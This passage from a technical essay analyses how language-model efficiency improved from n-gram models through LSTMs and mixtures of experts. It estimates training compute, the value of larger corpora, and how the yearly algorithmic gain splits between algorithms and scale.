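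A projection layer compresses the output of an 8,192-unit LSTM layer to 1,024 numbers before the network uses it again, without reducing the number of memory cells. This cuts the weights in the recurrent connections from 268 million (4 × 8,192 × 8,192) to 34 million, plus 8 million for the projection itself. The output layer also shrinks, because each of the 793,471 words in the vocabulary needs a vector of 1,024 numbers instead of 8,192.

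A comparison between two papers suggests how much compression helps. Jozefowicz and colleagues report a perplexity of 54.1 for an LSTM with 512 units and no compression, which has about 2.4 million weights outside its word tables. In their 2017 paper, Chelba and colleagues used 2,048 units compressed to 128 numbers. Their network has about as many of these weights, but its perplexity was 48, which is 0.17 bits better.

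The other device, importance sampling, makes the output layer cheaper during training. At each step the network has 2,560 words to predict. Instead of scoring the whole vocabulary for each of them, it scores the correct word and 8,192 randomly drawn noise words, which all 2,560 predictions share. That is about 100 times less computation. The network then learns to pick the real word out of the set:

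P(w is the real word) = [exp(score of w) / q(w)] / (the sum of exp(score) / q over all words in the set)

Here q is the probability of drawing a word as noise. Suppose the real word is "Tuesday", with an exponential of 6 and a q of 0.0002. The noise words are "the", with an exponential of 30 and a q of 0.05, and "and", with an exponential of 20 and a q of 0.02. Dividing each exponential by its q gives 30,000 for "Tuesday", 600 for "the" and 1,000 for "and", so "Tuesday" gets a probability of 0.95. Without the division it would get only 0.11. The division corrects for the fact that common words turn up as noise far more often than rare ones.

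Noise-contrastive estimation draws noise words in the same way but asks a separate yes-or-no question about each one. Jozefowicz and colleagues compared the two methods on an LSTM with 2,048 units:

| Passes through the corpus | Hours on 32 GPUs | GPU-hours | Noise-contrastive estimation | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 32 | 97 | 60 |
| 5 | 4 | 128 | 58 | 47.5 |
| 10 | 8 | 256 | 53 | 45 |
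| 20 | 14 | 448 | 49 | 44 |
| 50 | 34 | 1,088 | 46.1 | 43.7 |

Importance sampling did better after 5 passes than noise-contrastive estimation did after 20, so it needed less than a quarter of the training to reach the same level. Its lead shrank from 0.24 bits at 10 passes to 0.08 by the end. Both methods save time only in training.

A third change, character inputs, replaced the table of input vectors with a small convolutional network that computes each word's vector from its spelling. This shrank the input layer from 820 million weights to 72 million and improved perplexity from 30.6 to 30.0. Training became slightly slower, because the convolutional network has to be run, while looking up a vector in a table takes almost no arithmetic. Jozefowicz and colleagues also tried spelling-based vectors in the output layer, which shrank the model to 293 million weights but raised its perplexity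 to 39.8.

### Size and dropout

Most of the improvement came from making the models larger. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) reports the number of multiplications per word for most of these LSTMs, excluding the output layer. The figure for the single 8,192-unit layer is calculated from its dimensions.

| LSTM | Multiplications per word | Perplexity | Bits saved over the row above |
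|---|---|---|---|
| 512 units | 2.4 million | 54.1 | |
| 1,024 units | 4.7 million | 48.2 | 0.17 |
| 2,048 units | 9.4 million | 43.7 | 0.14 |
| 8,192 units, no dropout | 151 million | 37.9 | 0.21 |
| 8,192 units, with dropout | 151 million | 32.2 | 0.24 |
| Two layers of 8,192 units, with dropout | 151 million | 30.6 | 0.07 |

Dropout lowered perplexity more than the 16-fold increase in arithmetic that preceded it. The LSTMs could memorise enough to hurt their test scores even with 829 million words of text, and Jozefowicz and colleagues were surprised to see this in fairly small ones. Yang and colleagues later found no benefit from dropout on a version of the same benchmark, so the value of dropout seems to depend on the size of the network and the length of training. The LSTM design mattered less than either dropout or the added arithmetic, since a simple recurrent network of comparable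 size was about 5 points worse.

The 2,048-unit LSTM beat the old record perplexity of 51.3 after two hours, or 64 GPU-hours. The best model needed about 5 days (3,840 GPU-hours) to reach 35, 10 days (7,680) to reach 32.5 and 3 weeks (about 16,000) to reach its final 30.0. Each of the last two improvements roughly doubled the total training time and lowered the loss by about 0.11 bits per word.

Averaging ten LSTMs lowered perplexity to 26.1 but required training all ten. Adding the Kneser-Ney 5-gram to the average lowered it only to 25.1, a gain of 0.06 bits. In 2011, adding the same kind of n-gram model to a single recurrent network had gained 0.24 bits.

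### Converting hours to operations

Going by hours alone, the LSTM looks about 90 times as efficient as the 2013 network, since it reached 51.3 in 64 hours instead of 5,760. But the 64 are GPU-hours and the 5,760 are processor-hours. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes two ways to convert such figures to floating-point operations:

FLOP = processors × seconds × peak speed × share of peak speed in use

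FLOP = 2 × weights used per word × 3 × words processed

In the second formula, each weight needs one multiplication and one addition. The factor of 3 combines the prediction with the backward pass, which takes about twice as much arithmetic.

Both methods work for the LSTM. Shazeer and colleagues report a measured speed of 0.61 trillion FLOP per second per GPU for this network, so 64 GPU-hours come to 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Counting operations gives nearly the same result. The LSTM layer uses 9.4 million weights per word and the sampled output layer uses 4.2 million, which together require 82 million FLOP per word. The network processed about 1.9 billion words in two hours, for a total of 1.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

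Estimating the 2013 network's compute takes more guesswork. Chelba and colleagues trained it on a single machine, so the 24 "CPUs" must be cores or something close to them. A server core of the time could do 8 or 16 operations per clock cycle, or 24 to 48 billion per second at 3 GHz. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* assumes that training programs use 17% of a CPU's peak speed. At that rate, the 5,760 hours come to between 0.8 and 1.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Assuming 10% to 33% instead widens the range to between 0.5 and 3.3 × 10¹⁷. The true figure is unlikely to be below this range, because the hidden layer's recurrent weights alone would need 0.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP over ten passes.

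The compute-equivalent gain is the old method's compute divided by the new method's at equal perplexity. At a perplexity of 51.3, the gain from the 2013 network to the 2016 LSTM is between 0.3 and 2.4, with a middle value near 1. Even if the 24 cores had run at full speed throughout, the gain would be at most about 7. Nearly all of the apparent 90-fold improvement therefore came from faster hardware.

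The results of Williams and colleagues support the same conclusion. Interpolation between their 512-unit and 1,024-unit results suggests that a simple recurrent network averaged with a 5-gram would have reached a perplexity of 51.3 in about 35 hours on one GPU, about half the 64 GPU-hours the LSTM took on a chip of similar speed. However, the LSTM reached 51.3 without an n-gram model. Neither team was trying to minimize the compute needed to reach that perplexity, and a smaller LSTM might have needed less.

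### Beyond the scores that older models reached

The gain could be much larger at lower perplexities, but nobody trained a 2013-style network that far. Lowering perplexity from 51.3 to 35 requires a reduction of 0.55 bits. If each doubling of compute kept giving a reduction of 0.09 bits, a 2013-style network would need about 70 times as much compute. If the reduction instead kept shrinking by a tenth with each doubling, as it did between the two doublings that Chelba and colleagues tested, the network would need about 3,000 times as much.

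The compute the LSTM needed to reach this level is also uncertain. Shazeer and colleagues list 59 hours on 32 GPUs for the two-layer LSTM to reach a perplexity of 34.7, which at its measured speed comes to 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Jozefowicz and colleagues report that their best model took five days to reach 35, which would be twice as much compute. Kuchaiev and Ginsburg (2017), in *Factorization tricks for LSTM networks*, trained the two-layer LSTM for a week on four newer V100 GPUs and reached 35.1. At 33,800 words per second, that is about 25 passes through the corpus and 2.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

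The LSTM therefore used roughly 60 to 160 times as much compute as the 2013 network. The compute-equivalent gain at a perplexity of 35 could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 50, depending mainly on how one extrapolates from three points.

### Convolutions and mixtures of experts

An LSTM has to finish one word before it can start the next, which leaves parts of a GPU idle unless many sentences run at once. Dauphin, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks*, replaced the recurrence with stacked layers that each look at a few neighboring positions. Each layer computes

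output = (X∗W + b) × sigmoid(X∗V + c)

where X holds the vectors from the layer below and ∗ applies the same weights at every position. The sigmoid acts as a gate. The window of visible words grows with each layer, and the network can process all the words of a training sentence at the same time.

With one GPU and the same efficient output layer, the convolutional network reached a perplexity of 38.1 and a two-layer LSTM reached 39.8, a difference of 0.06 bits per word. A larger convolutional network reached 31.9 after two weeks on eight M40 GPUs, or 2,688 GPU-hours. Dauphin and colleagues compared this with the three weeks on 32 K40 GPUs that the large LSTM needed to reach 30.6. The M40 is faster than the K40, so the saving in compute is smaller than the saving in GPU-hours. If we assume a peak of 6.8 trillion FLOP per second (Epoch AI's average for hardware in 2016 papers) and 33% utilisation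 (OpenAI's figure for GPUs), the larger convolutional network used about 2.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The large LSTM had used about 3.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the time it reached 32.5, but the difference is well within the error of such estimates.

Kuchaiev and Ginsburg tried to reduce the computation in the LSTM. One version replaced the large weight matrix with the product of two smaller ones, and another split the layer into groups that do not exchange information. The first had a third as many LSTM weights and processed words 67% faster, but after a week of training its perplexity was 36.3, compared with 35.1 for the full network. A version with two groups reached 36.0.

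Shazeer and colleagues found a much larger saving. They placed a "mixture of experts" between two LSTM layers. Each expert is a small feedforward network, and a gating network chooses a few experts for each word:

y = G₁(x)E₁(x) + G₂(x)E₂(x) + …

G gives the weight of each expert and is zero for all but the chosen ones, so the program does not have to run the rest. In the smallest of the three large models, the gate picks 4 of 4,096 experts. That model has 4.3 billion parameters outside its word tables but uses 8.9 million of them per word.

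Without correction, the gate keeps sending inputs to the same few experts, because those get more training and so perform better. Shazeer and colleagues added penalties for uneven use, which lowered perplexity from 39.8 to about 35.6 in a version with 256 experts.

| Model | GPU-hours (K40) | FLOP | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer LSTM, 10 passes | 1,888 | 7.4 × 10¹⁸ | 34.7 |
| Two-layer LSTM, about 100 passes | about 16,000 | 6.3 × 10¹⁹ | 30.6 |
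| Mixture of experts, low budget | 240 | 6.4 × 10¹⁷ | 34.1 |
| Mixture of experts, medium budget | 544 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 31.3 |
| Mixture of experts, high budget | 1,504 | 8.4 × 10¹⁸ | 28.0 |

The low-budget mixture did slightly better than the ten-pass LSTM with about a twelfth of the arithmetic, so the compute-equivalent gain is about 12. This estimate is much firmer than the one for 2013 to 2016 because Shazeer and colleagues measured the speed of both models on the same type of GPU. They also trained several networks that did about as much arithmetic per word as the mixture but didn't choose among experts. Those networks reached perplexities between 44.7 and 46.1, so choosing among thousands of experts reduced the loss by about 0.4 bits.

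The added experts took up memory even though most of the weights are unused at any moment, and each pass through the corpus improves an expert only on the words that the gate sends to it. Adding experts also brought diminishing returns. Going from 4 experts to 256 lowered perplexity from 45.0 to 35.7, but going from 256 to 4,096 lowered it only to 34.1. OpenCodePapers, a website that collects benchmark scores, lists 24.0 for a 4.9-billion-parameter model from 2018.

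### Where the figures can mislead

Even for the low-budget mixture, the size of the saving depends on the unit. Shazeer and colleagues write that the mixture needed only 6% of the LSTM's computation, a 17-fold saving in multiplications per word, excluding the output layer. The saving is 12-fold with the output layer included, and 8-fold in GPU-hours, because the mixture did fewer computations per second on each GPU.

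FLOP are a poor unit for n-gram models. Building the Kneser-Ney 5-gram takes about five counts per word and a little arithmetic for each stored n-gram, or roughly 10¹⁰ operations. Converting its 300 processor-hours at the CPU speeds assumed above would give about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations or more, which is too high by a factor of hundreds of thousands. The time is spent sorting and moving data, and the main constraint is memory. Williams and colleagues needed 69 gigabytes to store a 5-gram trained on 8 billion words, even in a compact format. More arithmetic would not improve such a model, so it makes little sense to ask how much extra compute it would need to match a neural network.

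Parameter counts are no better as a guide. For modern transformers, a common rule puts training compute at 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives it as a shortcut for such models. It assumes that every parameter takes part in every prediction. The models on this benchmark break that assumption in several ways:

| Model | Parameters | FLOP by the rule | Better estimate | Rule too high by |
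|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kneser-Ney 5-gram | 1.76 billion | 9 × 10¹⁸ | about 10¹⁰ | almost a billion times |
| Recurrent, 1,024 units, with n-gram features | 20 billion | 1 × 10²¹ | 0.5 to 3.3 × 10¹⁷ | 3,000 to 20,000 times |
| LSTM, 2,048 units, 10 passes | 0.83 billion | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 5.6 × 10¹⁷ | 70 times |
| Two-layer LSTM, 10 passes | 1.8 billion | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 7.4 × 10¹⁸ | 12 times |
| Mixture of experts, low budget | 5.1 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁰ | 6.4 × 10¹⁷ | 400 times |

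Most of the recurrent network's 20 billion parameters are weights for particular n-grams, and only a tiny fraction of them are used to predict any one word. In the LSTMs, nearly all the parameters belong to input vectors, which the program only looks up, or to output vectors, about 1% of which are sampled at each training step.

The rule can err in the other direction when a network runs several times per word. In *Character-Level Language Modeling with Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks*, Hwang and Sung (2016) predicted text character by character and reached a word-level perplexity of 60.7. They stress that their network beat the Kneser-Ney 5-gram with 2% of its parameters, 35 million against 1.76 billion. But words on this benchmark average about five characters, and part of the network runs for each character. If that part holds half the weights, the network does more than 100 million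 multiplications per word. The 2,048-unit LSTM has 24 times as many parameters as their network but does only about 14 million multiplications per word in training, and it reached a perplexity of 43.7.

Mistakes also spread from paper to paper. Dauphin and colleagues list the 2013 recurrent network as trained on 24 GPUs, but Chelba and colleagues used only CPUs. Anyone converting that entry to FLOP would overstate the network's compute by about two orders of magnitude, and so also overstate the gain since 2013. The same table gives a perplexity of 23.3 for a grouped LSTM, which comes from an early version of Kuchaiev and Ginsburg's paper. The corrected version reports 36.0 for their best grouped network.

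The published hours cover only the final run. Shazeer and colleagues searched for the best dropout rate for each of their models in steps of 0.1, so the low-budget mixture's 240 GPU-hours account for only one of several runs. Jozefowicz and colleagues tried many sizes and layouts but didn't say how long that took. The search can be far larger on small corpora, where Melis and colleagues ran 1,500 trials to find their best LSTM. Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* argues that consistent reporting would make it easier to tell how much progress came from scale and how much from new algorithms.

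Finally, training a model for longer has a different effect from training a larger one. Between 8 and 34 hours, the 2,048-unit LSTM improved by only 0.04 bits, although its compute more than quadrupled. Among finished models, doubling the number of units from 1,024 to 2,048 improved the result by 0.14 bits. A larger network stopped early might therefore have reached a perplexity of 43.7 with less compute than the small one used. To find the least compute needed to reach a given perplexity, researchers would have to train models of many sizes and record their scores throughout training. Nobody published such a set of runs on this benchmark between 2013 and 2017, so each compute figure here is what one model used, which may be well above the minimum.

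## Measuring what bigger corpora bought

Every model on the One Billion Word Benchmark was trained on the same corpus, so those results can't show how much a larger corpus helps. Measuring that requires training one method on corpora of different sizes and testing it on the same text each time. Between one million and 38 million words, each doubling of the corpus lowered a trigram model's cross-entropy by about a quarter of a bit per word. Other methods gain more or less from extra text, and much of the gain can disappear when that text comes from a different source than the test text.

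### Trigram models on 1 to 38 million words

Rosenfeld's 1994 experiments on the *Wall Street Journal* allow the cleanest calculation, because he trained each system on three sizes of corpus. Converted to bits per word, his perplexities are:

| System | 1 million words | 5 million | 38 million | Bits saved by the extra text | Bits per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back-off trigram | 8.07 | 7.43 | 6.71 | 1.36 | 0.26 |
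| Trigram and caches | 7.59 | 7.06 | 6.46 | 1.13 | 0.22 |
| Trigram, caches and maximum entropy | 7.35 | 6.75 | 6.15 | 1.20 | 0.23 |

Together, Rosenfeld's additions saved 0.72 bits at the smallest size and 0.56 at the largest. The extra text saved about twice as much. A plain trigram trained on 38 million words did slightly better than the complete system trained on 5 million.

The trigram's rate of improvement barely slowed, from 0.27 bits per doubling in the first interval to 0.25 in the second. Chen and Goodman saw a similar pattern in their simple Jelinek-Mercer models, whose cross-entropy fell steadily as the corpus grew, though by slightly less with each doubling.

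These rates depend on the set-up, however. The Kneser-Ney 5-gram that Mikolov and colleagues trained on newspaper text in 2010 improved by only 0.12 bits per doubling of the training data between 200,000 and 6.4 million words. How the vocabulary is chosen can also affect the rate. Goodman kept his vocabulary fixed, so a larger corpus helped partly because it included vocabulary words that were missing from the smaller one.

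Goodman suspected that adding training text often improved results with fewer resources than a new method would need. He cited other researchers' system that reduced word errors by 12% but needed four times the storage and 32 times the processor time, and he thought more training text could probably have achieved about as much. His own combined model beat a Katz trigram by 0.76 bits on 284 million words. If the trigram had kept gaining between 0.12 and 0.26 bits each time the text doubled, it would have needed 8 to 80 times as much text, or roughly 2 to 23 billion words, to match the combined model.

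### Counting words on the web

*Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) describes n-gram models that Google trained on up to 2 trillion tokens, about 7,000 times the size of Goodman's largest corpus six years earlier. The models contained up to 300 billion n-grams, spread over many machines.

Translation could make use of this much text because only part of the system needed translated sentences. For a French sentence f, the system looked for the English sentence e with the highest value of

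P(e) × P(f | e)

The second factor has to be estimated from pairs of translated texts, which are scarce. But P(e) is an ordinary language model, so it can be trained on any English web page.

Kneser-Ney smoothing was expensive at this scale, so the Google team invented a cruder method called stupid backoff. For word pairs, its scores are:

S(w | v) = c(v w)/c(v), if the pair v w occurred in training

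S(w | v) = α × S(w), if it never occurred

S(w) is the word's share of the corpus. For longer contexts, the program likewise drops one word at a time until it finds a sequence that occurred. In a patent application published under the same title, Brants, Popat and colleagues (2008) explain that α can be constant, vary with the length of the n-gram, or be tuned to give the best translations. The method doesn't need discounts or a left-over weight for each context, so a machine can calculate scores directly from the counts it holds.

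In the invented corpus, a word that followed "on" in one of the 100 occurrences of "on" scores the full 0.01. If α is 0.4, "Tuesday" scores 0.4 × 0.0002 = 0.00008 after "on", and "Francisco" scores 0.0002. Ranking "Francisco" above "Tuesday" is the mistake that Kneser-Ney smoothing was designed to prevent. The scores also add up to more than 1, because the scores of the words that did follow "on" already add up to 1. That does no harm in translation, where the system only compares candidate sentences, but perplexity can't be calculated without rescaling the scores.

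Chelba and colleagues did this for the One Billion Word Benchmark:

| 5-gram model | Processor-hours | Perplexity | Bits behind Kneser-Ney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kneser-Ney | 300 | 67.6 | |
| Katz | 200 | 79.9 | 0.24 |
| Stupid backoff | 80 | 87.9 | 0.38 |

At the rates of improvement above, stupid backoff would need about three to nine times as much text to make up the 0.38 bits. Using more text made sense for a company that had trillions of words but too few machines to smooth them properly. Brants and colleagues found that stupid backoff came close to Kneser-Ney smoothing in quality as the corpus grew. It was also more useful in combination with other models than its perplexity would lead one to expect. When Chelba and colleagues averaged all their models, the best weights were 0.20 for stupid backoff and only 0.06 for Kneser-Ney.

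Most engineers lacked Google's machines and the memory to build Kneser-Ney models on very large corpora, so they used less text or simpler smoothing. Better software removed much of this obstacle. On 302 million tokens, the free toolkit KenLM built a Kneser-Ney model with 7.7% of the memory and 14% of the time that SRILM needed. By 2014, researchers had built an unpruned Kneser-Ney 5-gram model on 975 billion tokens of English from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Large n-gram models like this one improved translations into several languages by 0.5 to 1.4 BLEU points.

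The Common Crawl model contained more than 500 billion distinct n-grams, compared with 1.1 billion for the One Billion Word Benchmark. About 1,200 times as much text produced at least 450 times as many distinct n-grams. Even at this scale, new text mostly kept adding new sequences, although some were surely misspellings and other noise from web pages.

A 5-gram model can't use sequences longer than five words, however much text it has. *Infini-gram* (2024) removes this limit and counts sequences in a corpus of more than a trillion tokens. A text of a trillion tokens contains about 5 × 10²³ sequences, too many to store in a table, so the program searches an index of the text instead. For each prediction, it finds the longest run of preceding tokens that occurs anywhere in the corpus and counts what came next. These counts can improve the predictions of existing neural models, so they contain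 information that the networks had not fully learned. This supports using counts to supplement a neural network, but it doesn't show how close counting alone could come to matching one.

### LSTMs on growing shares of a corpus

Just before transformers took over, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured what extra text was worth to an LSTM. They shuffled the One Billion Word corpus and took shares of it from 0.1% to 40%, or about 800,000 to 330 million words. To save computation, they kept only the 10,000 most frequent words as the vocabulary. For each share, they trained networks of several sizes without dropout and kept the one that did best on a fixed set of held-out sentences. The best losses followed a power law:

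loss = α × (number of training words)^−0.0656

The loss here is the cross-entropy, and α is a constant that depends on the design of the network. Each doubling of the text multiplies the loss by 2^−0.0656, or 0.956, which is a cut of 4.4%. The best network also had to grow, with its number of parameters proportional to the number of training words raised to the power 0.69. These two exponents give the following values for a two-layer LSTM, all relative to the smallest share:

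| Share of the corpus | Training words | Loss | Parameters | Parameters × words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8 million | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 8 million | 0.86 | 4.9 | 49 |
| 10% | 83 million | 0.74 | 24 | 2,400 |
| 40% | 330 million | 0.68 | 62 | 25,000 |

The last column is a rough guide to the arithmetic in one pass through the text. Reducing the loss by a third took 400 times as much text and about 25,000 times as much arithmetic per pass, so the extra text would have helped little without much more computation.

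The exponent hardly changed with the network's design. Four-layer LSTMs were about 1.5% worse than two-layer ones, and recurrent highway networks had a very different structure, but all of them improved with more data at almost exactly the same rate. Networks that predicted text character by character improved faster, with an exponent of about −0.094. Switching them to the Adam training method lowered the loss by about 5% and left the exponent almost the same.

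Each doubling of the corpus cut the loss of Rosenfeld's trigram by about 3.5% in both intervals, which gives an exponent of about −0.05 by the same measure. At a loss of 7 bits, a doubling would save 0.24 bits at the trigram's rate and 0.31 bits at the LSTM's. This suggests that LSTMs gained more from extra text, but the evidence is weak because the trigram's exponent comes from only three corpus sizes, the vocabularies differed, and the LSTMs got larger as the corpus grew.

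When the word models reached 10% of the corpus, their losses began to exceed the power law's predictions, so Hestness and colleagues searched harder for good settings. Larger batches and learning rates closed much of the gap. The exponent therefore reflects extra tuning of the largest networks.

The line also cannot continue forever, because it would eventually fall below the entropy of English. Hestness and colleagues expected the curve to flatten near that limit, which they had not yet reached in any real task.

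A network of fixed size levels off much earlier. In speech recognition, a model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of recordings, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. Mikolov's small recurrent networks had similarly lost some of their lead over n-grams on 400 million words. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) argues that the earlier power laws could not predict how well a given network would do on a given amount of text. Its experiments therefore varied network size and the amount of text together, using versions of AWD-LSTM as small as 1/4,096 of the full size and as little as 1/32 of the Penn Treebank and WikiText-2.

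### Why better methods change the value of text

Because loss falls so slowly as the corpus grows, a small improvement in the method has the same effect as adding a lot of text. Suppose a new design lowers the loss by 5% at every corpus size. With an exponent of −0.0656, the old design needs 2.2 times as much text to match it, whether the corpus has a million words or a billion. For the character networks, whose curve is steeper, the 5% improvement from Adam was equivalent to training on about 1.7 times as much text.

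An improvement of this kind doesn't make the next doubling of text more valuable in bits. In fact, the doubling saves 5% less than before, because it removes the same percentage of a smaller loss. Extra text becomes more valuable only if the new method's lead grows with the corpus. For any two methods,

extra bits the new method gains from more text = its lead on the large corpus − its lead on the small corpus

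*Putting It All Together* shows that a larger corpus can increase or reduce the benefit of a modeling technique. When the training text grew from 100,000 to 290 million words, a Kneser-Ney 5-gram improved by 0.36 bits more than a trigram, because long contexts are useful only once they recur. A trigram with a cache improved by 0.39 bits less from the same extra text than one without, because the cache had already made up for some of what the small corpus lacked.

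Recurrent networks behaved like the longer n-grams. In the 2010 experiments by Mikolov and colleagues, the cross-entropies in bits per word were:

| Training words | Kneser-Ney 5-gram | 5-gram averaged with one recurrent network | Saved by the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 8.39 | 8.08 | 0.31 |
| 6.4 million | 7.79 | 7.29 | 0.50 |
| Saved by the text | 0.60 | 0.80 | |

Cross-entropy fell by 1.11 bits from the weakest result to the strongest. Counting the larger corpus first and the network second attributes 0.60 bits, or 55% of the drop, to the corpus. Counting the network first attributes 0.80 bits, or 72%, to the corpus. The difference of 0.19 bits appears only when both change, so assigning it to either one requires choosing an order. Some of it may also be due to computation, since larger corpora generally needed larger networks.

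### When the extra text comes from somewhere else

Hestness and colleagues shuffled their corpus so that every subset would contain the same mixture of text, but in practice a corpus usually grows by adding new kinds of text. Accordingly, Chelba and colleagues list the amount of training data, its quality and its match to the test data as factors in performance.

The meeting recogniser that Mikolov and colleagues used in 2010 had its own n-gram model, trained on more than 1.3 billion words, most of which were almost certainly not meeting transcripts. That is almost eight doublings more text than the 5.4 million words of transcripts used to train their small 5-gram, but the word error rate was only 1.6 percentage points lower. At Chen and Goodman's rate of 5.4 points per bit, that difference is equivalent to about 0.3 bits, or 0.04 bits per doubling. The conversion is rough because the rate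 comes from a different recogniser, but the result is far below the 0.12 to 0.26 bits per doubling in the newspaper experiments.

Such a mismatch can make a new method look better than it is. A single recurrent network trained on the same transcripts as the small 5-gram almost matched the large n-gram model. Its lead over the small 5-gram was 1.5 points, or about 0.28 bits by the same conversion. At the newspaper rates, the 5-gram would have caught up with two to five times as many words of meeting transcripts, far less than the 240 times as much text that a comparison of word counts alone would suggest.

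Durrett and Klein (2011), in *An Empirical Investigation of Discounting in Cross-Domain Language Models*, found a reason why large amounts of mismatched text help so little. When the training and test texts come from the same source, the ideal discount is roughly the same for every count, as Kneser-Ney smoothing assumes. If that discount is 1, a count of 10 is too high by 10% and a count of 100 by only 1%, so counts become proportionally more accurate as the corpus grows. When the two texts come from different sources, the ideal discount grows almost in proportion to the count. If it is 30% of the count, 100 occurrences should count as 70 and 1,000 as 700, so adding mismatched text makes the counts larger but not proportionally more accurate. Durrett and Klein built this growing discount into a Kneser-Ney model, which had lower perplexity on mismatched text than the modified Kneser-Ney and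 Jelinek-Mercer models.

A simpler remedy is to train one model on the small matched corpus and another on the large mismatched one, then average their probabilities with weights chosen on matched text. Goodman found that this worked quite well and that his attempts to improve on it failed. The weights also show whether the large corpus adds anything to the small one, since a model trained on useless text will get a weight near zero.

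Corpus size can also mislead when text is repeated. Chelba and colleagues removed duplicate sentences from the One Billion Word Benchmark. Keeping them would have made the corpus 1.8 doublings larger without adding any new sentences.

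## Estimating the yearly efficiency gain and splitting it between algorithms and scale

Hestness and colleagues measured the value of extra text by training networks. Another approach, which requires no new training, is to fit one formula to published scores and estimate how much less compute later models needed for the same performance. The best-known such estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given perplexity halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. But data from before 2017 are sparse, and when transformers are left out, the results of the fit are consistent with both rapid progress and decline.

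### A scaling law that includes the year

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) gathered about 400 models from some 200 papers, all with scores on the Penn Treebank, WikiText-2 or WikiText-103. For 231 of them, they had all four inputs to their formula: perplexity, publication date, parameter count and training corpus size. They kept at most three models per paper so a few long papers would not dominate the result.

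They started from a scaling law that other researchers had measured on transformers:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of words or tokens of training text. The second term is the loss due to the network's limited size, the third is the loss due to limited text, and E is the floor set by the entropy of the text. Ho and colleagues left E out of their main fit because their data could not pin it down. They then let parameters and text count for more each year:

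effective N = N × exp(a × years)

effective D = D × exp(b × years)

If b is 0.7, a million words in one year are worth two million words a year earlier. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two growth rates add, and the time in which a given amount of compute becomes worth twice as much is

doubling time = ln 2 / (a + b)

With a at 0.35 and b at 0.7, this gives 0.66 years, or about eight months.

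The fitted values are quite different from those in that example. In the final version of the paper, which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference later in 2024, a is about −0.01 and b about 1.27. Ho and colleagues do not take these separate rates literally, which would mean that network designers made no progress in using parameters while the effective size of a given corpus grew by a factor of three and a half every year. When they refitted the formula to random resamples of the data, a tended to fall whenever b rose, and only the sum was reasonably stable.

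b is also a ratio of two small numbers, the fraction by which the data term shrinks each year (0.038) and the exponent β (0.030). With β at either end of its 90% interval, 0.020 or 0.050, the same yearly shrinkage would give a doubling time of about 4 or 11 months.

### How firm the eight months are

The preprint and the final version give different figures:

| Doubling time in months | Preprint | Final version |
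|---|---|---|
| Preferred formula | 8.4 (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 (90% interval 3.3 to 11.3) |
| Several formulas pooled | 7.8 (95% interval 1.5 to 17.6) | 7.5 (90% interval 1.7 to 22.5) |
| Without transformers | 8.8 (95% interval −30.6 to 34.8) | no central figure (90% interval −11.7 to 8.0) |

The final abstract rounds the pooled result to 8 months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. Between the two versions, Ho and colleagues corrected errors in their data and pooled a wider range of formulas. The pooled 95% interval widened from 1.5–17.6 months to 0.9–24.6 months.

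With an eight-month doubling time, the compute needed for a given score falls 2.8-fold in a year. At 22 months it falls 1.5-fold, and at 2 months 64-fold. Over five years, these rates compound to reductions of about 180-fold, 7-fold and a billion-fold. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the fastest rates in their own intervals.

The main estimate is a cut in perplexity of about 10% a year, or 0.15 bits per token, which is small compared with the formula's errors. When Ho and colleagues left out one model at a time and predicted its loss from the rest, the preferred formula was typically off by about 0.31 bits. A formula with no yearly progress was off by about 0.36 bits. Including yearly progress clearly improves the predictions but leaves most of the scatter unexplained.

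Ho and colleagues also made a more direct check by comparing the training compute of models published between 2019 and 2023 that reached similar scores. They found halving times of 12 and 17 months, depending on the score they chose. Both times are within the pooled interval but well above its centre, which implies slower progress.

### The years before 2017

The data begin in 2012, so the estimate does not cover Kneser-Ney smoothing, caches or the first neural language models. Ho and colleagues did not know the training compute of any model from before 2014. They also left out cache models, compressed networks and networks designed by a search program, because these may scale differently. This excludes the neural cache and the machine-designed cell, two notable results from 2016.

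Ho and colleagues tested whether the pace of progress changed by allowing one doubling time before a cutoff year and another after it, trying each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was slower before the cutoff every time. They describe the difference as very pronounced for 2017 and usually marginal for the other years, but show the values only in a chart. If the pace really changed at the start of 2017, cutoffs a year earlier or later should have shown much of the same difference. They concluded that they had no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, and that their method was too weak to rule out a smaller one.

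They also fitted the formula without transformers, which removes nearly half the models. The preprint's central estimate of the doubling time is 8.8 months, close to the general rate, but the interval runs from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative doubling time means that efficiency was getting worse. Because a slow change in either direction has a long doubling time, this interval includes very rapid progress and very rapid decline, and excludes only rates near zero. The estimate therefore can't show whether recurrent networks improved at the general rate. Even a precise result would not have isolated the years before 2017, because researchers kept publishing recurrent networks and other alternatives to the transformer after that.

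The definition of D causes another problem for this period, because it counts the words in the corpus but ignores how many passes training makes over them. From the large LSTM of 2014 to AWD-LSTM in 2017, the loss on the Penn Treebank fell by 0.45 bits, or 0.15 bits a year, which is also the general trend. The corpus was the same and AWD-LSTM had fewer parameters, so under this method the whole fall would count as better algorithms. But AWD-LSTM made many more passes, so its training took about five times as much arithmetic.

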